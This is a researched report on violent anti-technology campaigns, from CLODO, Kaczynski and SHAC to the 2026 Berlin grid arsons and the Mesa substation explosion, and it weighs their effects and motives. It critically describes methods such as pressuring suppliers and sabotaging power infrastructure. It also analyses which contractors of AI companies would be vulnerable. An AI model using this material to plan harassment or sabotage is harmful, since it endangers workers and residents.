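CLODO and the Wisconsin bombers both meant to avoid casualties. The Wisconsin Historical Society writes that the four men tried to set off their bomb when the building was vacant, and Karl Armstrong later said he had checked a room with its lights on and found no one. But scientists often work at night, and he could not see into every laboratory from outside. In 1986 Armstrong said the bombers had at first felt they should never have done it, but he had since come to think the bombing was justified, though it should have been done "more responsibly". He apologised in 1989, and by then he accepted that the only responsible way would have been to search the building room by room and force everyone out.

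CLODO's members usually broke into offices at night and started fires from inside, which was safer because they had a better chance of noticing anyone who was there. Huck's *The French anarchists who took on sinister tech giants* compares CLODO to pranksters and contrasts the group with Action Directe, which assassinated people.

Luck also helped limit casualties. A local newspaper reported that the fire at Sperry-Univac could have caused casualties if a row of display cases had not contained it. In July 1980 a security guard exchanged gunfire with an intruder near the computer at CII Honeywell Bull in Toulouse. Nobody identified the intruder. CLODO insisted that it had placed and timed the prefecture bomb to rule out accidents, but the Wisconsin bombers had wrongly believed that their building was empty.

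### Effects on the use of computers

No available evidence shows that the Sterling Hall bombing changed how the Army or universities used computers or mathematics. Its clearest effects were a death, injuries and the loss of other people's research.

CLODO's attacks cost their targets much more than the Luddites' attacks cost a hosier, but the targets were large companies and a government, which could bear the loss more easily. The group predicted that the bombing would paralyse the prefecture for several weeks, though it expected officials to reply that they had copies of the files in Paris. It is unclear how long the disruption lasted, but copies in another city would have limited it to the time needed to restore the service. At least one later writer on information warfare credited CLODO and similar groups with making Europeans more aware of how vulnerable their computers were. This is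 plausible, but it would mean that the attacks led people to protect computers better rather than use fewer of them.

In May 1972 the Red Army Faction, a West German far-left group, bombed an American military headquarters in Heidelberg and killed three soldiers. *Has oido hablar de CLODO*, a Spanish pamphlet sympathetic to such attacks, claims that the bomb destroyed a computer that coordinated air raids on Vietnam, interrupting the raids for days. The claim appears in a footnote without evidence, so it should not be counted as a success for sabotage.

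The introduction to *Memory Loss* expresses admiration for CLODO but concedes that much of what it fought against has become part of daily life. It also says that attacking individual computers is more futile than ever, because there are so many of them and their data is often backed up elsewhere.

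## Violent campaigns against researchers since 1978

CLODO and the Wisconsin bombers attacked buildings but meant to spare the people inside. Between 1978 and 1995, Ted Kaczynski, an American mathematician, posted and planted bombs intended to kill. Animal rights and environmental activists burned university laboratories in the same decades, usually at night. Some also threatened the staff, bankers and insurers of one testing company. From 2011, a Mexican group inspired by Kaczynski sent bombs to scientists and claimed responsibility for murders that other people had committed.

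### Kaczynski's bombs

Kaczynski resigned from teaching at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1969 and later moved to a cabin in Montana. His first bomb injured a security officer at Northwestern University, near Chicago, in May 1978. In November 1979 another went off in the luggage hold of an airliner with 78 people on board. The plane landed safely only because the bomb malfunctioned, according to Il Post's *Quando fu arrestato Unabomber* (2026). The FBI named the case UNABOM after the universities and airlines among the early targets, and the press called the unknown bomber the Unabomber.

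Kaczynski's 16 bombs killed three people and injured 23. He repeatedly targeted computing. In 1982 a bomb he sent to the head of computer science at Vanderbilt University injured a secretary who opened the package, as Mamamia's *For 17 years, the 'Unabomber' wreaked havoc in America* (2026) recounts. A bomb in 1985 killed Hugh Scrutton, who owned a computer shop in Sacramento, and another exploded at a computer shop in Salt Lake City in 1987. In 1993 a bomb badly injured David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale. The other two people Kaczynski killed were Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive, and Gilbert Murray, a timber industry lobbyist.

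Many of the victims had little to do with the technology Kaczynski hated, because he could not control who opened his packages. Murray died opening a parcel addressed to his predecessor, and the officer at Northwestern and the secretary at Vanderbilt were also hurt opening other people's post. There is no sign that the bombs slowed computer science. Gelernter went back to work, and the field grew enormously during the campaign.

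### The argument of his manifesto

Kaczynski set out his reasons in a 35,000-word essay, *Industrial Society and Its Future*. He argued that people need goals that take real effort, and that they need to reach some of them largely by their own decisions. He called this the "power process". For most of history, in his view, getting food and staying safe were such goals. Industrial society provides food and safety in return for little more than obedience, so people fill the gap with "surrogate activities", which they take up mainly to have something to strive for. He counted most scientific research among them.

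He then argued that technology takes away freedom in steps that each look attractive. His example was the car. The first drivers gained freedom and pedestrians lost nothing, but cities then spread out until most people had to drive, under rules they had no real part in making. People usually accept each invention when they consider it on its own, so nobody ever gets to decide on technology as a whole.

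Kaczynski thought people could not keep the good parts of technology and drop the rest, because the parts depend on each other. Modern medicine, for instance, needs advanced chemistry, electronics and an economy rich enough to pay for them. He concluded that reform would fail and that only a revolution against the economic and technological basis of society could work. He left open whether it would be violent. He admitted that a sudden collapse would kill many people, since the world could not feed its population without machines, but he thought a later collapse would be worse.

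In a few paragraphs of the essay on intelligent machines, Kaczynski expected people to hand over decisions gradually because the machines would make better ones, until society became too complex to run without them and switching them off "would amount to suicide". If humans kept control, he thought a small elite would hold it and would no longer need the rest of humanity. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted this passage in a widely read essay in 2000. Joy was a friend of Gelernter and condemned the bombings, but he thought the argument needed an answer.

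Sean Fleming, a political theorist, has traced much of Kaczynski's essay to the French philosopher Jacques Ellul, the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman, none of whom called for bombings. The weakest step in the essay's argument is the claim that nobody can separate good technology from bad. Governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer and kept refrigerators. Kaczynski could reply that such limits last only where they barely hinder the system, and competition between companies and countries over AI gives some support to that reply. But even if every step were right, the argument would give no reason to think that killing an advertising executive brings the revolution he wanted closer.

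Kaczynski said he had to kill to get the essay noticed, which would make the bombings a form of propaganda of the deed. But in a 1971 journal entry, he wrote that he acted merely from a desire for revenge.

### How his family recognised him

The FBI had more than 150 people on the case but almost no useful leads. Kaczynski built his bombs from scrap, posted or planted them in different cities, and chose victims with no obvious connection. He did not belong to any group that an informer could join. The FBI opened a telephone line in 1993 and received more than 50,000 tips, nearly all of them useless.

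In 1995 Kaczynski offered to stop killing if *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* published his essay. Donald Graham, then head of the *Post*, feared that agreeing would invite similar demands, according to Correio Braziliense's *Unabomber* (2026). FBI agents also opposed publication at first, but changed their minds because the writing was so distinctive that they expected somebody to recognise it. The *Post* printed the essay that September, after about three months of deliberation.

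Publication of the manifesto gave Kaczynski the audience he wanted, but it also led to his arrest. Linda Patrik, the wife of his brother David, had never met him but noticed that the bomber's ideas resembled his. David recognised phrases in the manifesto from his brother's letters and from a text he had read in 1971, and he contacted the FBI. Agents arrested Kaczynski at his cabin on 3 April 1996. He pleaded guilty in 1998 and died in prison in 2023.

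### Fires at university laboratories

The Animal Liberation Front (ALF) began in Britain in 1976 and the Earth Liberation Front (ELF) in 1992. Neither had formal members. Anyone could carry out an attack and claim it in the group's name if they followed its published guidelines, which were to cause economic damage and avoid harming people or animals. American authorities have attributed no deaths to either group, although firefighters had to enter some of the buildings that attackers set on fire.

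In April 1987 ALF activists set fire to an animal diagnostics laboratory under construction at the University of California, Davis, causing several million dollars of damage. The university finished the building. In 1992 Rod Coronado took part in a raid on Michigan State University, where a fire destroyed decades of a scientist's records on mink. The Michigan State fire was smaller, but it may have harmed research more, because records that exist in only one place are much harder to replace than a building.

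In the best-known ELF attack on a university, a cell burned down much of the Center for Urban Horticulture at the University of Washington in May 2001 because its members mistakenly believed that a scientist there, Toby Bradshaw, was genetically engineering poplar trees. He was breeding them by conventional methods. The fire ruined the work of colleagues who had nothing to do with poplars, including plants of an endangered wildflower that they hoped to return to the wild. The university rebuilt the centre within about four years.

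The FBI broke up the cell by persuading one member to record conversations with the others. The cell was part of a network responsible for a string of arsons across the western United States. In 2007 a federal judge in Oregon sentenced ten people to between three and 13 years in prison. The ELF's loose structure, which let anyone act in its name, had kept strangers out but did not protect members once one of them cooperated with the FBI.

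Threats to individuals sometimes worked where arson failed. In 2006 Dario Ringach, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave up research on monkeys after activists harassed him and his family. Activists had also left a firebomb at the wrong house while targeting one of his colleagues. Other researchers at the university continued their work, and in 2009 several hundred people marched there in support of animal research.

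### The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences

Huntingdon Life Sciences, based in Cambridgeshire, tested drugs and chemicals on animals for other companies. In 1997 a British television documentary showed its staff mistreating dogs. Activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) two years later to close the company down.

SHAC's organisers understood that Huntingdon could survive protests at its gates but needed other firms to operate. They published the names of its lenders, shareholders, insurers, customers and suppliers, and often the home addresses of their employees. Some supporters wrote letters and held lawful protests, while others made hoax bomb threats, damaged cars and homes, and sent neighbours letters that falsely accused employees of child abuse. In February 2001 attackers with wooden clubs beat Huntingdon's managing director, Brian Cass, outside his house.

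The method worked on one firm after another. Banks and insurers earned little from Huntingdon, so they had little reason to expose their staff to months of threats by keeping it as a client. The Royal Bank of Scotland ended its loan in early 2001, and Huntingdon survived because Stephens, an American investment firm, refinanced it. Stephens later pulled out too. When no commercial bank would give Huntingdon an account, the Bank of England provided one. After Huntingdon's insurance broker, Marsh, left in 2002, the British government arranged cover. In 2005 the New York Stock Exchange postponed the listing of Huntingdon's parent company shortly before trading was due to begin.

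Prosecutors took several years to find charges that fitted the campaign, because much of the publishing and protesting was legal and the people making threats were hard to identify. In 2006 a jury in New Jersey convicted six American activists and SHAC's American organisation. In 2009 an appeals court upheld the convictions in *United States v. Fullmer*, with one of the three judges dissenting in part. The same year, a British court sentenced seven organisers to between four and 11 years for conspiracy to blackmail. By then Parliament had made it a specific offence to use crimes or threats to break up an animal research organisation's contracts.

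SHAC ended in 2014 without having shut Huntingdon down. Huntingdon merged with another company in 2015, and animal testing continued at its sites. The campaign forced Huntingdon to find new lenders, insurers and auditors, which must have cost money and taken up managers' time, but the available evidence does not show how many tests the company lost. Customers who left could have the same tests done elsewhere.

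Delays are easier to see in construction projects. In July 2004 the main contractor for a new animal laboratory at Oxford University withdrew after activists threatened its shareholders and attacked a supplier. The university found another contractor and kept its name secret, and work resumed after about 16 months. The laboratory opened in 2008. Cambridge University dropped its plans for a primate research centre in 2004, citing rising costs, including security.

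Research on animals increased across Britain. The Home Office recorded about 2.6 million procedures in 2001 and 4.1 million in 2013. Much of the rise came from breeding genetically modified animals, which counts as a procedure, so the figures are a poor measure of how many experiments took place. They still make it unlikely that the campaigns reduced animal research nationally, though it might have grown faster without them.

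### Supplier pressure on AI companies

AI companies also depend on firms that could stop doing business with them, such as chip makers, lenders and builders, and some smaller developers rent all their computing power from other companies. Campaigners may lawfully ask any of these firms to end the relationship. The Huntingdon campaign shows how much more pressure firms face when a few supporters add threats to that request, even if most of the others disapprove.

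The largest developers would be harder to isolate than Huntingdon. They spend so much that a chip maker or cloud company would lose a large part of its income by refusing to serve them, and several have partners or owners with enough money to replace a lender that withdrew. Governments that want domestic AI might also help them, as the British government helped Huntingdon, a much less important company.

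Smaller contractors are more exposed. For a concrete supplier or security firm, a data centre may be one job among many, and the firm's managers may live nearby. Threats against such a firm could delay a building for months, as at Oxford, though a developer with other sites might lose very little time. The closest match to Huntingdon would be a small AI company with one landlord, few investors and no powerful partner, but such a company is unlikely to be training the most capable models.

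### The claims of Individualists Tending to the Wild

Individualists Tending to the Wild, known by its Spanish initials ITS, appeared in April 2011, when a parcel bomb seriously injured an employee at a university near Mexico City. The group opposed nanotechnology and scientific progress in general, and later described itself as eco-extremist. Its early methods resembled Kaczynski's, but in a 2012 letter he criticised the group for naive plans and a weak grasp of how past social movements had worked.

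The group's most serious confirmed attack on scientists came in August 2011 at the Monterrey Institute of Technology. A parcel bomb injured Armando Herrera Corral's legs and damaged his hearing, and a splinter pierced the lung of his colleague Alejandro Aceves López. The next day, at another research centre, police removed a bomb meant for Herrera's brother, also a scientist. The National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM) said it would continue its nanoscience work.

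Several of the killings that ITS claimed turned out to be the work of other people.

| Date | Event that ITS claimed | What investigators concluded |
|---|---|---|
| August 2011 | Bomb at the Monterrey Institute of Technology; two professors injured | Authorities attributed it to ITS |
| November 2011 | Shooting of Ernesto Méndez Salinas, a UNAM researcher | A criminal gang with no link to ITS killed him |
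| February 2013 | Parcel bomb; a postal worker injured | No confirmation that ITS sent it |
| February 2016 | Two parcel bombs to government offices in Jalisco; neither exploded | State prosecutors attributed them to ITS |
| June 2016 | Killing of a manager at UNAM's chemistry faculty | A stabbing after an argument with a co-worker; ITS had claimed a shooting |
| May 2017 | Killing of Lesvy Berlín Osorio, a young woman found dead at UNAM | Her boyfriend strangled her |
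| June 2018 | Fire at a timber yard in Mexico City | An electrical fault |

*War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) attributes the killing of a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico in 2011 to ITS. Lubrano does not name the victim, but the description best fits Méndez Salinas, who worked in biotechnology. If so, the claim conflicts with what Mexican investigators found, and the death should not be counted as a killing by opponents of technology.

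Official findings can also be wrong. Prosecutors in Mexico City first said that Osorio had killed herself, and changed course after her family and many others objected. A court convicted her boyfriend in 2019. Governments may prefer to deny that a terrorist group is active. The group could therefore have carried out an attack that the authorities did not confirm, but the authorities identified a different culprit or cause in four of the seven cases in the table.

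ITS lost almost nothing by making false claims. Newspapers and broadcasters repeated its statements without checking them, and a Mexican radio programme interviewed the group by email after the 2016 killing. CLODO, by contrast, had offered evidence for its first claim. Claiming other people's crimes made ITS look far more dangerous than it was, and these false claims also distort later counts of attacks.

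The totals vary accordingly. Lubrano says ITS claimed 48 attacks. Italy's Polizia di Stato, in *Operazione “misantropia” la Digos di Milano arresta un anarchico* (2022), held it responsible for more than 100, with seven deaths, but did not list the dead. Besides the three killings in the table, ITS claimed those of a priest and two campers. Investigators attributed the priest's death to a personal dispute and treated the campers' as armed robbery.

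The group also claimed attacks abroad, some of which certainly happened. A parcel bomb injured Óscar Landerretche, chairman of the Chilean mining company Codelco, at his home in January 2017, and a bomb at a bus stop in Santiago injured five people two years later. Chilean prosecutors charged a 28-year-old man in 2019 over a series of attacks and said he had acted alone. The Chilean press reported that he had been in contact with ITS, but ITS denied that he was a member. Landerretche doubted that Chile had an eco-terrorist group.

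In March 2022, Italian police arrested a 47-year-old man from Turin and accused him of belonging to ITS. They alleged that he founded the website that published the group's claims and ran it with four people in South America. If that is true, much of what looked like an international network may have been a few people using a shared website to publicise whatever attacks they heard about.

### Kaczynski's later readers

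On 3 April 2026, thirty years to the day after Kaczynski's arrest, Italian police arrested a 25-year-old political science student in Rome (Lubrano gives his age as 26). Investigators allege that he used Instagram to present Kaczynski as a model, publish instructions for making guns and explosives, and name data centres and American investment firms as targets. Lubrano identifies the account as Nature_Pilled and describes the student as an anarcho-primitivist, someone who sees civilisation as oppressive and wants to return to pre-industrial life.

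Early reports differ on how far he had gone. Sky TG24's *Pianificava azioni terroristiche ispirate a Unabomber, arrestato* (2026) opens by saying he planned terrorist acts, but the charges it lists are training others for terrorism and glorifying terrorist crimes. According to Il Post's *La polizia ha arrestato un estremista anarchico con l'accusa di aver istigato* (2026), police seized knives, a Japanese sword and fertiliser, and sent the fertiliser for tests to see whether he could have meant it for explosives. None of the reports describes an attack he had prepared against a particular site.

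The size of his audience is also uncertain. Most reports give more than 200,000 followers, but RTL 102.5's *Arrestato a Teramo anarchico che ispirandosi a Unabomber dava isruzioni su instagram* (2026) gives 20,000. Even 20,000 is far more than the readership of most anarchist blogs, though many people may have followed the account for its pictures and jokes about nature.

The judge who ordered the student's detention saw an "alarming" progression from announcing aims for the next five years to showing targets and then publishing technical instructions. Certastampa's *INCHIESTA TERRORISMO, OGGI L’INTERROGATORIO DELL’“UNABOMBER” D’ABRUZZO* reports that the judge chose prison over milder measures partly to stop him communicating with followers. The student admitted some of the allegations under questioning, according to Certastampa's *PRIME AMMISSIONI DELL' "UNABOMBER" ABRUZZESE, LA SUA "CROCIATA"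 PARTÌ DA UN INQUINAMENTO*. In online chats he had apparently traced his environmental views to a case of pollution near his home, a much more ordinary grievance than Kaczynski's theory of history, which the student may have found only later.

Anti-Tech Resistance, a movement founded in France in 2022, also takes much of its thinking from Kaczynski, especially his later books. Its members want to destroy the technological system, which they define as the interdependent technologies developed since the first industrial revolution, and return to pre-industrial tools. Like Kaczynski, they think reform is impossible. However, they operate openly and are known only for legal activism. They hold workshops, conferences and debates, and in February 2025 they organised a counter-summit to the international AI summit in Paris.

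Some of their protests are more disruptive. In November 2024 members blockaded a cybersecurity conference in Rennes over its support for military and civilian uses of AI, and in April 2025 they interrupted an environmental summit in Paris. A blockade may break the law, but it is closer to civil disobedience than to sabotage.

Anti-Tech Resistance has shown no commitment to violence, so it falls outside anti-technology extremism. Its critics, many of them on the French left, call it reactionary and suspect that its refusal to side with left or right hides its real intentions. Workshops and blockades seem unlikely to bring about the collapse its members want, and some members might lose patience with lawful methods, but that possibility is not evidence of a plot. Lubrano, writing a month after the firebombing of Sam Altman's home, warns that treating such movements as terrorists could push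 people towards violence by appearing to confirm what anti-technology extremists already say about surveillance and control.

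## Attacks on the power supply in Berlin and Arizona

Attacks on the electricity grid around Berlin since 2024 have mostly cut off homes and ordinary businesses, although an opponent of AI might expect such an attack to stop several data centres at once. A network called the Vulkangruppe ("Volcano Group") claimed responsibility for a fire that halted Tesla's car factory near the city in 2024 and another that blacked out south-west Berlin in January 2026. It listed AI's demand for energy among its reasons for the second fire. In June 2026 an explosion damaged an Arizona substation that supplies a data centre, and investigators have not publicly given a motive.

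### Who the Vulkangruppe are

The group first appeared in 2011, when it sabotaged railway infrastructure in Berlin. It objected that Germany used the railway to project military force and transport nuclear technology, according to Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure*. Later claims of responsibility often carried the name of an Icelandic volcano, such as Katla or Grimsvötn. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Nach Angriff auf Stromnetz* links this to the Icelandic eruption that disrupted European air traffic in 2010.

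Berlin's domestic intelligence service classes the group as violent anarchists. German authorities believe it has no central leadership, which fits the pattern of insurrectionary anarchism. Anyone can use the name, as with the Earth Liberation Front, so a shared signature is weak evidence that the same people carried out two attacks. Süddeutsche Zeitung reports that the security authorities knew of eleven claimed incidents by 2024, with more since. Lubrano counts at least 13 attacks on technology infrastructure.

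### Three attacks around Berlin

Accounts of anti-technology violence often group three attacks on Berlin's electricity together, although the Vulkangruppe claimed only two of them.

| Attack | Length of disruption | Who lost power | Estimated cost | Who claimed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grünheide, March 2024 | Several days at the factory | Tesla and thousands of households | "Several hundred million euros", according to Tesla | Vulkangruppe |
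| Adlershof, September 2025 | About 60 hours | About 50,000 households and businesses | Up to €70 million | Anarchists who did not use the Vulkangruppe's name |
| Lichterfelde, January 2026 | Just over four days | About 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses | No reliable total | Vulkangruppe |

Attackers burned an electricity pylon at Grünheide before dawn on 5 March 2024. Tesla evacuated some 12,000 workers, and surrounding villages and around 2,000 households in outlying districts of Berlin also lost power, according to DW's *Tesla sabotage in Germany* (2024). The attackers said they wanted to cause the biggest possible blackout at the factory, and accused Tesla of using up natural resources and exploiting workers. They objected to car-making and to Tesla's owner, and AI had little to do with it. Elon Musk called them possibly the "dumbest eco-terrorists in the world" for stopping the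 production of electric cars instead of petrol ones.

Tesla's estimate of its losses looks high. The factory was meant to build 750 cars a day, so a full week's stoppage would have meant 5,250 fewer cars. At an assumed price of €45,000 each, that is about €236 million in sales, and the company could have made some of those cars later. Tesla's estimate may include damaged equipment and the cost of restarting production, but the company also had reason to emphasise the harm from the attack.

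The fire had no visible effect on Tesla's plans. Environmental campaigners were already protesting lawfully against an expansion of the factory, and the local council approved a revised version of the expansion two months after the fire. Anarchists also targeted Tesla elsewhere. Lubrano describes a campaign in spring 2025 in which attackers struck Tesla dealerships in several European cities after a call on anarchist blogs.

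The September 2025 attack hit the pylons that supplied the Adlershof technology park in south-east Berlin. The attackers accused the companies there of working for the arms industry. The online encyclopedia entry *Vulkan Group* includes the attack in its history of the Vulkangruppe but notes that nobody claimed it immediately. Lubrano attributes it only to anarchists. This is the safer attribution because the letter that later appeared did not bear the group's name.

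The outage lasted about 60 hours, according to van der Kraats in *Brandanschlag legt Berliner Stromnetz lahm*, and reached far beyond the technology park. In *Tatverdächtige identifiziert*, Mandurino (2026) reports an estimate of up to €70 million in damage from this outage, not the longer blackout in January.

Investigators have made more progress on the Adlershof attack than on most attacks of this kind. In March 2026 they searched 17 homes and other premises in four German towns and cities, and they suspect four people aged 28 to 36 of anti-constitutional sabotage. The four have challenged in court the seizure of phones and other equipment, including devices for detecting hidden microphones. If they win, prosecutors might be unable to use that evidence.

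### The blackout of January 2026

Early on Saturday 3 January 2026, attackers set fire to a cable bridge over the Teltow Canal, near a gas-fired power station in Lichterfelde. The fire destroyed or damaged five high-voltage and ten medium-voltage cables, according to Heise's *Vulkangruppe claims responsibility for Berlin power outage*.

More than 100,000 people lost electricity in freezing weather. Many also lost heat and hot water, because most heating systems need electric pumps and controls. DW (2026) also reported disrupted railway lines and widespread internet outages. Emergency services and charities opened shelters in schools and sports halls and helped move care home residents somewhere warm. The army supplied diesel and staff for emergency generators, mainly at care homes. According to OSW, a Polish research institute, the city offered to pay for hotel rooms.

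The grid operator reconnected about 10,000 households within a day, but on Tuesday roughly 25,000 still had no power. It finished a temporary repair on Wednesday 7 January, a day earlier than it had forecast. The blackout was Berlin's longest since the Second World War.

The blackout damaged Berlin's mayor, Kai Wegner, politically. He called the attack terrorism, but his conduct during the emergency drew months of criticism. In July he withdrew as his party's leading candidate in the coming city election, after what Koch-Klaucke (2026), in *Halbes Jahr nach Stromausfall in Berlin*, calls half a year of excuses and untruths. This large political effect was unrelated to the attackers' aims, and there is no sign that the blackout led Berlin to limit fossil fuels or data centres.

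### The place of AI in the claim

The attackers claimed responsibility online the next day in a text whose title DW translates as "Cutting Off the Rulers' Power". It ran to about 2,500 words, according to Transformers Magazine's *Militants claim arson attack on Berlin grid*, and the stated target was the fossil fuel economy. The attackers wrote that they had successfully sabotaged the gas power station and that power cuts were not their aim.

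The activists named AI and data centres among the causes of an "insatiable" hunger for energy that they said was devouring the planet. BeBeez's *Activists responsible for Berlin power cuts cite data centers in pamphlet* (2026) quotes their description of cloud computing as "gigantic, energy-guzzling data centers and server farms" that also consume drinking water. They also complained that smartphones isolate people and make them carry out their own surveillance, and that people who refuse digital services can no longer pay with cash or book anything. CLODO had made a similar argument about computers and control in 1980, but without the concern for the climate.

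The saboteurs ended their statement by urging others to sabotage power grids, data centres and the chip industry, as well as the car and arms industries, air travel, villas, yachts and golf courses. AI was therefore a genuine grievance but one of many, and calling the fire simply an attack on AI would be misleading. Their choice of target also suggests this, since they attacked a gas power station's cables and named the station as what they had sabotaged.

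Their claim that they did not want power cuts is hard to accept, because burning the cables that carry electricity to a district cuts off the people who live there. They also said they had chosen wealthy districts, and they expressed little sympathy for villa owners, though they apologised to poorer residents. In a second statement on 8 January, they wrote that they would have waited for warmer weather if they had known the full consequences. This suggests that they misjudged the harm, much as the Wisconsin bombers did, though anyone could have foreseen that a power cut in January would leave people cold.

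### Doubts about who wrote it

Some Germans doubted that left-wing militants were responsible. While Berlin's interior department called the claim of responsibility authentic, a federal ministry still said authorship was not conclusively settled, according to cash.ch's *Ministerium*.

*Red Flag*, an opinion column in The Left Berlin, sets out the main grounds for suspicion. It says some of the phrasing sounds AI-generated, such as the odd word *Metropolenländer* for rich countries. A Social Democratic politician wondered whether the attackers had inside information. Russian intelligence services had previously tried to organise vandalism in the name of environmentalism. People on social media also pointed out that the far-right AfD had asked questions in parliament about the grid in that part of Berlin.

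These points are weak evidence. German radicals have called rich countries "metropoles" for decades, so the word is less strange than it looks. Militants who hate AI can still use a chatbot or translation software, and opposition parties routinely ask about infrastructure. Franziska Giffey, the city's economy senator, thought the attackers had probably chosen the place from public data, in which case they needed no insider, but the attackers claimed that the cables were "not publicly documented".

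On 7 January, people who said they belonged to the original Vulkangruppe of 2011 disowned the fire and every other recent attack in the group's name. They said they had opposed military deployments and arms exports, and had never meant to harm basic services. The January attackers rejected the theory of a foreign plot in a statement reported in Brussels Signal's *German group that claimed to be behind Berlin blackout denies Russian involvement* (2026). This denial proves little, because foreign agents would also deny involvement.

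Computer Weekly notes that nobody can verify who wrote any of these statements. But both the claim and the disavowal could be genuine if a new group of militants took over a name that an older group had stopped using. This is the simplest explanation, and the police's judgement that the claim is authentic gives it some support.

Federal prosecutors are investigating suspected membership of a terrorist organisation, anti-constitutional sabotage and arson. They offered a €1 million reward for four weeks and received several hundred tips. In mid-July 2026 the federal criminal police would not tell Koch-Klaucke whether they had a promising lead. Days later, according to Mandurino, a Sunday newspaper reported that the police had identified specific suspects. The police did not name them, and nobody has reported a trial.

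In a separate case, police arrested a 48-year-old man who had claimed responsibility for several attacks on the German grid, and federal prosecutors took over the investigation in September 2026. The headline of Abendzeitung's *Über 160 Sabotageziele?* (2026) raises the possibility of more than 160 targets. His arrest is not evidence of who set the fires in Berlin, and his case should count as an attack on AI only if investigators find that opposition to AI was his motive.

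### The explosion in Mesa

In the early morning of 21 June 2026, a 23-year-old man allegedly broke into a fenced substation in Mesa, Arizona. The substation belongs to the utility Salt River Project and supplies a nearby data centre. Prosecutors say he was trying to place a home-made explosive device on electrical equipment when it went off and started a fire. He called the emergency services, and an ambulance took him to hospital in a critical condition with severe burns. Police at first said he had been electrocuted.

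The damage came to about $148,000, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation*. The utility reported no power cuts, so the data centre probably didn't need its backup supply.

KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* reports that a grand jury indicted the man in October and that he first appeared before a judge on 13 November. The county attorney announced the indictment on 24 November. Rossmann (2026), in *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation*, lists the five counts: arson, first-degree burglary, criminal damage and two of misconduct involving weapons. None is a terrorism charge. The man remains in custody on a $1 million bond, and the court has scheduled his trial for 10 March 2027. Focal News' *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (2026) describes that date as tentative and adds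 that the FBI and the federal explosives agency joined the investigation.

Nobody has publicly established a motive. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Suspect electrocuted while tampering with Mesa utility substation, police say* quotes a Mesa detective as saying in June that it was "still unknown". The accounts of the November indictment describe what the substation supplies but give no reason for the attack. KJZZ's headline refers to a "substation for data centers", which readers could misread as saying that he attacked it because of the data centers.

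Other American cases show that the target of an attack is a poor guide to its motive. In 2025 the Department of Justice announced charges against a man over damage to six substations in Washington State. Prosecutors alleged that he and his accomplices wanted to disable security systems so they could burgle shops and cash machines, according to *Ex-Tacoma resident indicted in substation attacks that caused widespread outages*.

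In February 2026 a 23-year-old law student drove a car into a substation near Las Vegas and killed himself. Police found books on white supremacy, environmental extremism and both left-wing and right-wing opposition to government (CBS News, *Car-ramming incident at power substation near Las Vegas investigated as possible terrorism*, 2026). The Mesa suspect may have wanted to stop a data centre, but he may equally have had a motive that nobody has guessed. Until the trial or an official statement provides evidence of his motive, his case belongs among attacks on equipment that AI may depend on, not among attacks by opponents of AI.

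### Why homes lose power before data centres

A cable or substation usually serves many customers, so attackers who want to cut off one company tend to cut off its neighbours as well. Lubrano describes a 2022 attack near Grenoble, France, by anarchists who objected to two makers of semiconductors and other electronic components. Thousands of people and hundreds of businesses lost power. During the Cannes Film Festival in 2025, saboteurs cut power to about 160,000 homes. In their statement, they mentioned local technology factories as well as the festival.

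Few homes have backup power, but a data centre normally has batteries that take over as soon as the grid fails and last several minutes, which gives diesel generators time to start. Operators usually store enough fuel for a day or more and arrange for deliveries after that. Many large sites also have more than one connection to the grid. Generators also kept hospitals in south-west Berlin working through the blackout.

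The trade publication DatacenterDynamics, in an article republished by BeBeez, found no major reports of interruptions at data centres during the Berlin blackout. One operator, NorthC, said the attack had not affected it. The evidence is incomplete because DatacenterDynamics also asked three other companies, whose answers are not recorded. Some of the 2,200 businesses that lost power must have had small server rooms, and many of those would have gone down. But there is no evidence that any commercial data centre lost service, let alone one training an AI model.

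The internet outages are consistent with this, because home routers, street cabinets and many mobile phone masts run on local electricity. When that supply fails, residents lose their connection even if the servers they want to reach are still running. A militant who saw a dark district with no phone signal could easily have overestimated the damage to the digital economy.

Backup power has limits. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs many generators, which need regular fuel deliveries in a long outage. Some operators also buy less backup for chips that only train models, because a training run can resume from its last checkpoint. In a power cut at such a site, the developer would lose the work done since that checkpoint and the time until electricity returned, which is far less than it would lose if the data centre were destroyed.

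How soon power returns depends on the damage and on whether other lines and spare parts are available. Operators can often reconnect some customers within hours by sending electricity along other lines, as in Berlin, but the rest must wait for repairs. High-voltage cables need specialist crews, who must make the site safe before they start, and snow and frozen ground slowed the work in January. Large transformers can take much longer to replace because manufacturers build most of them to order. Utilities that keep and share spare parts recover faster.

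### Protecting the grid

In April 2013 unidentified gunmen fired on the Metcalf substation, near San José, California, and disabled 17 transformers. The operator prevented a major blackout by rerouting power, but the repairs took nearly a month and cost more than $15 million. The following year the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the national transmission grid, ordered the mandatory standard that is the main American rule on the physical security of substations.

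Under this standard, CIP-014, owners of large transmission substations must identify which substations could cause a widespread grid failure if destroyed. For those sites, they must assess the threats and write a security plan. Independent reviewers check both the selection and the plan.

Critics object that the standard covers only a small share of American substations and lets owners decide how to protect them. In December 2022 gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut power to about 45,000 customers, roughly as many as in Berlin. The commission then asked the industry's standards body whether the rule should cover more sites. In 2023 the body advised against widening it, although it found that owners were assessing their risks inconsistently. There is a reasonable case for this advice, because the United States has tens of thousands of substations and customers would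 pay for guarding them. The loss of most substations would cause only a local outage, though that could still leave tens of thousands of people without heat.

The Mesa case suggests that redundancy may protect the power supply better than fences. The suspect allegedly got past the substation's fence, yet no customer lost power. This may be partly luck, since the device injured him before he had finished placing it.

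Germany had no general law on the physical protection of critical infrastructure when the Berlin cables burned. The Bundestag was considering one, the KRITIS umbrella law, and OSW expected the attack to make it stricter. The Bundestag passed it later that month. The law requires operators of critical installations to assess their risks, prepare plans for keeping services running, and report serious incidents.

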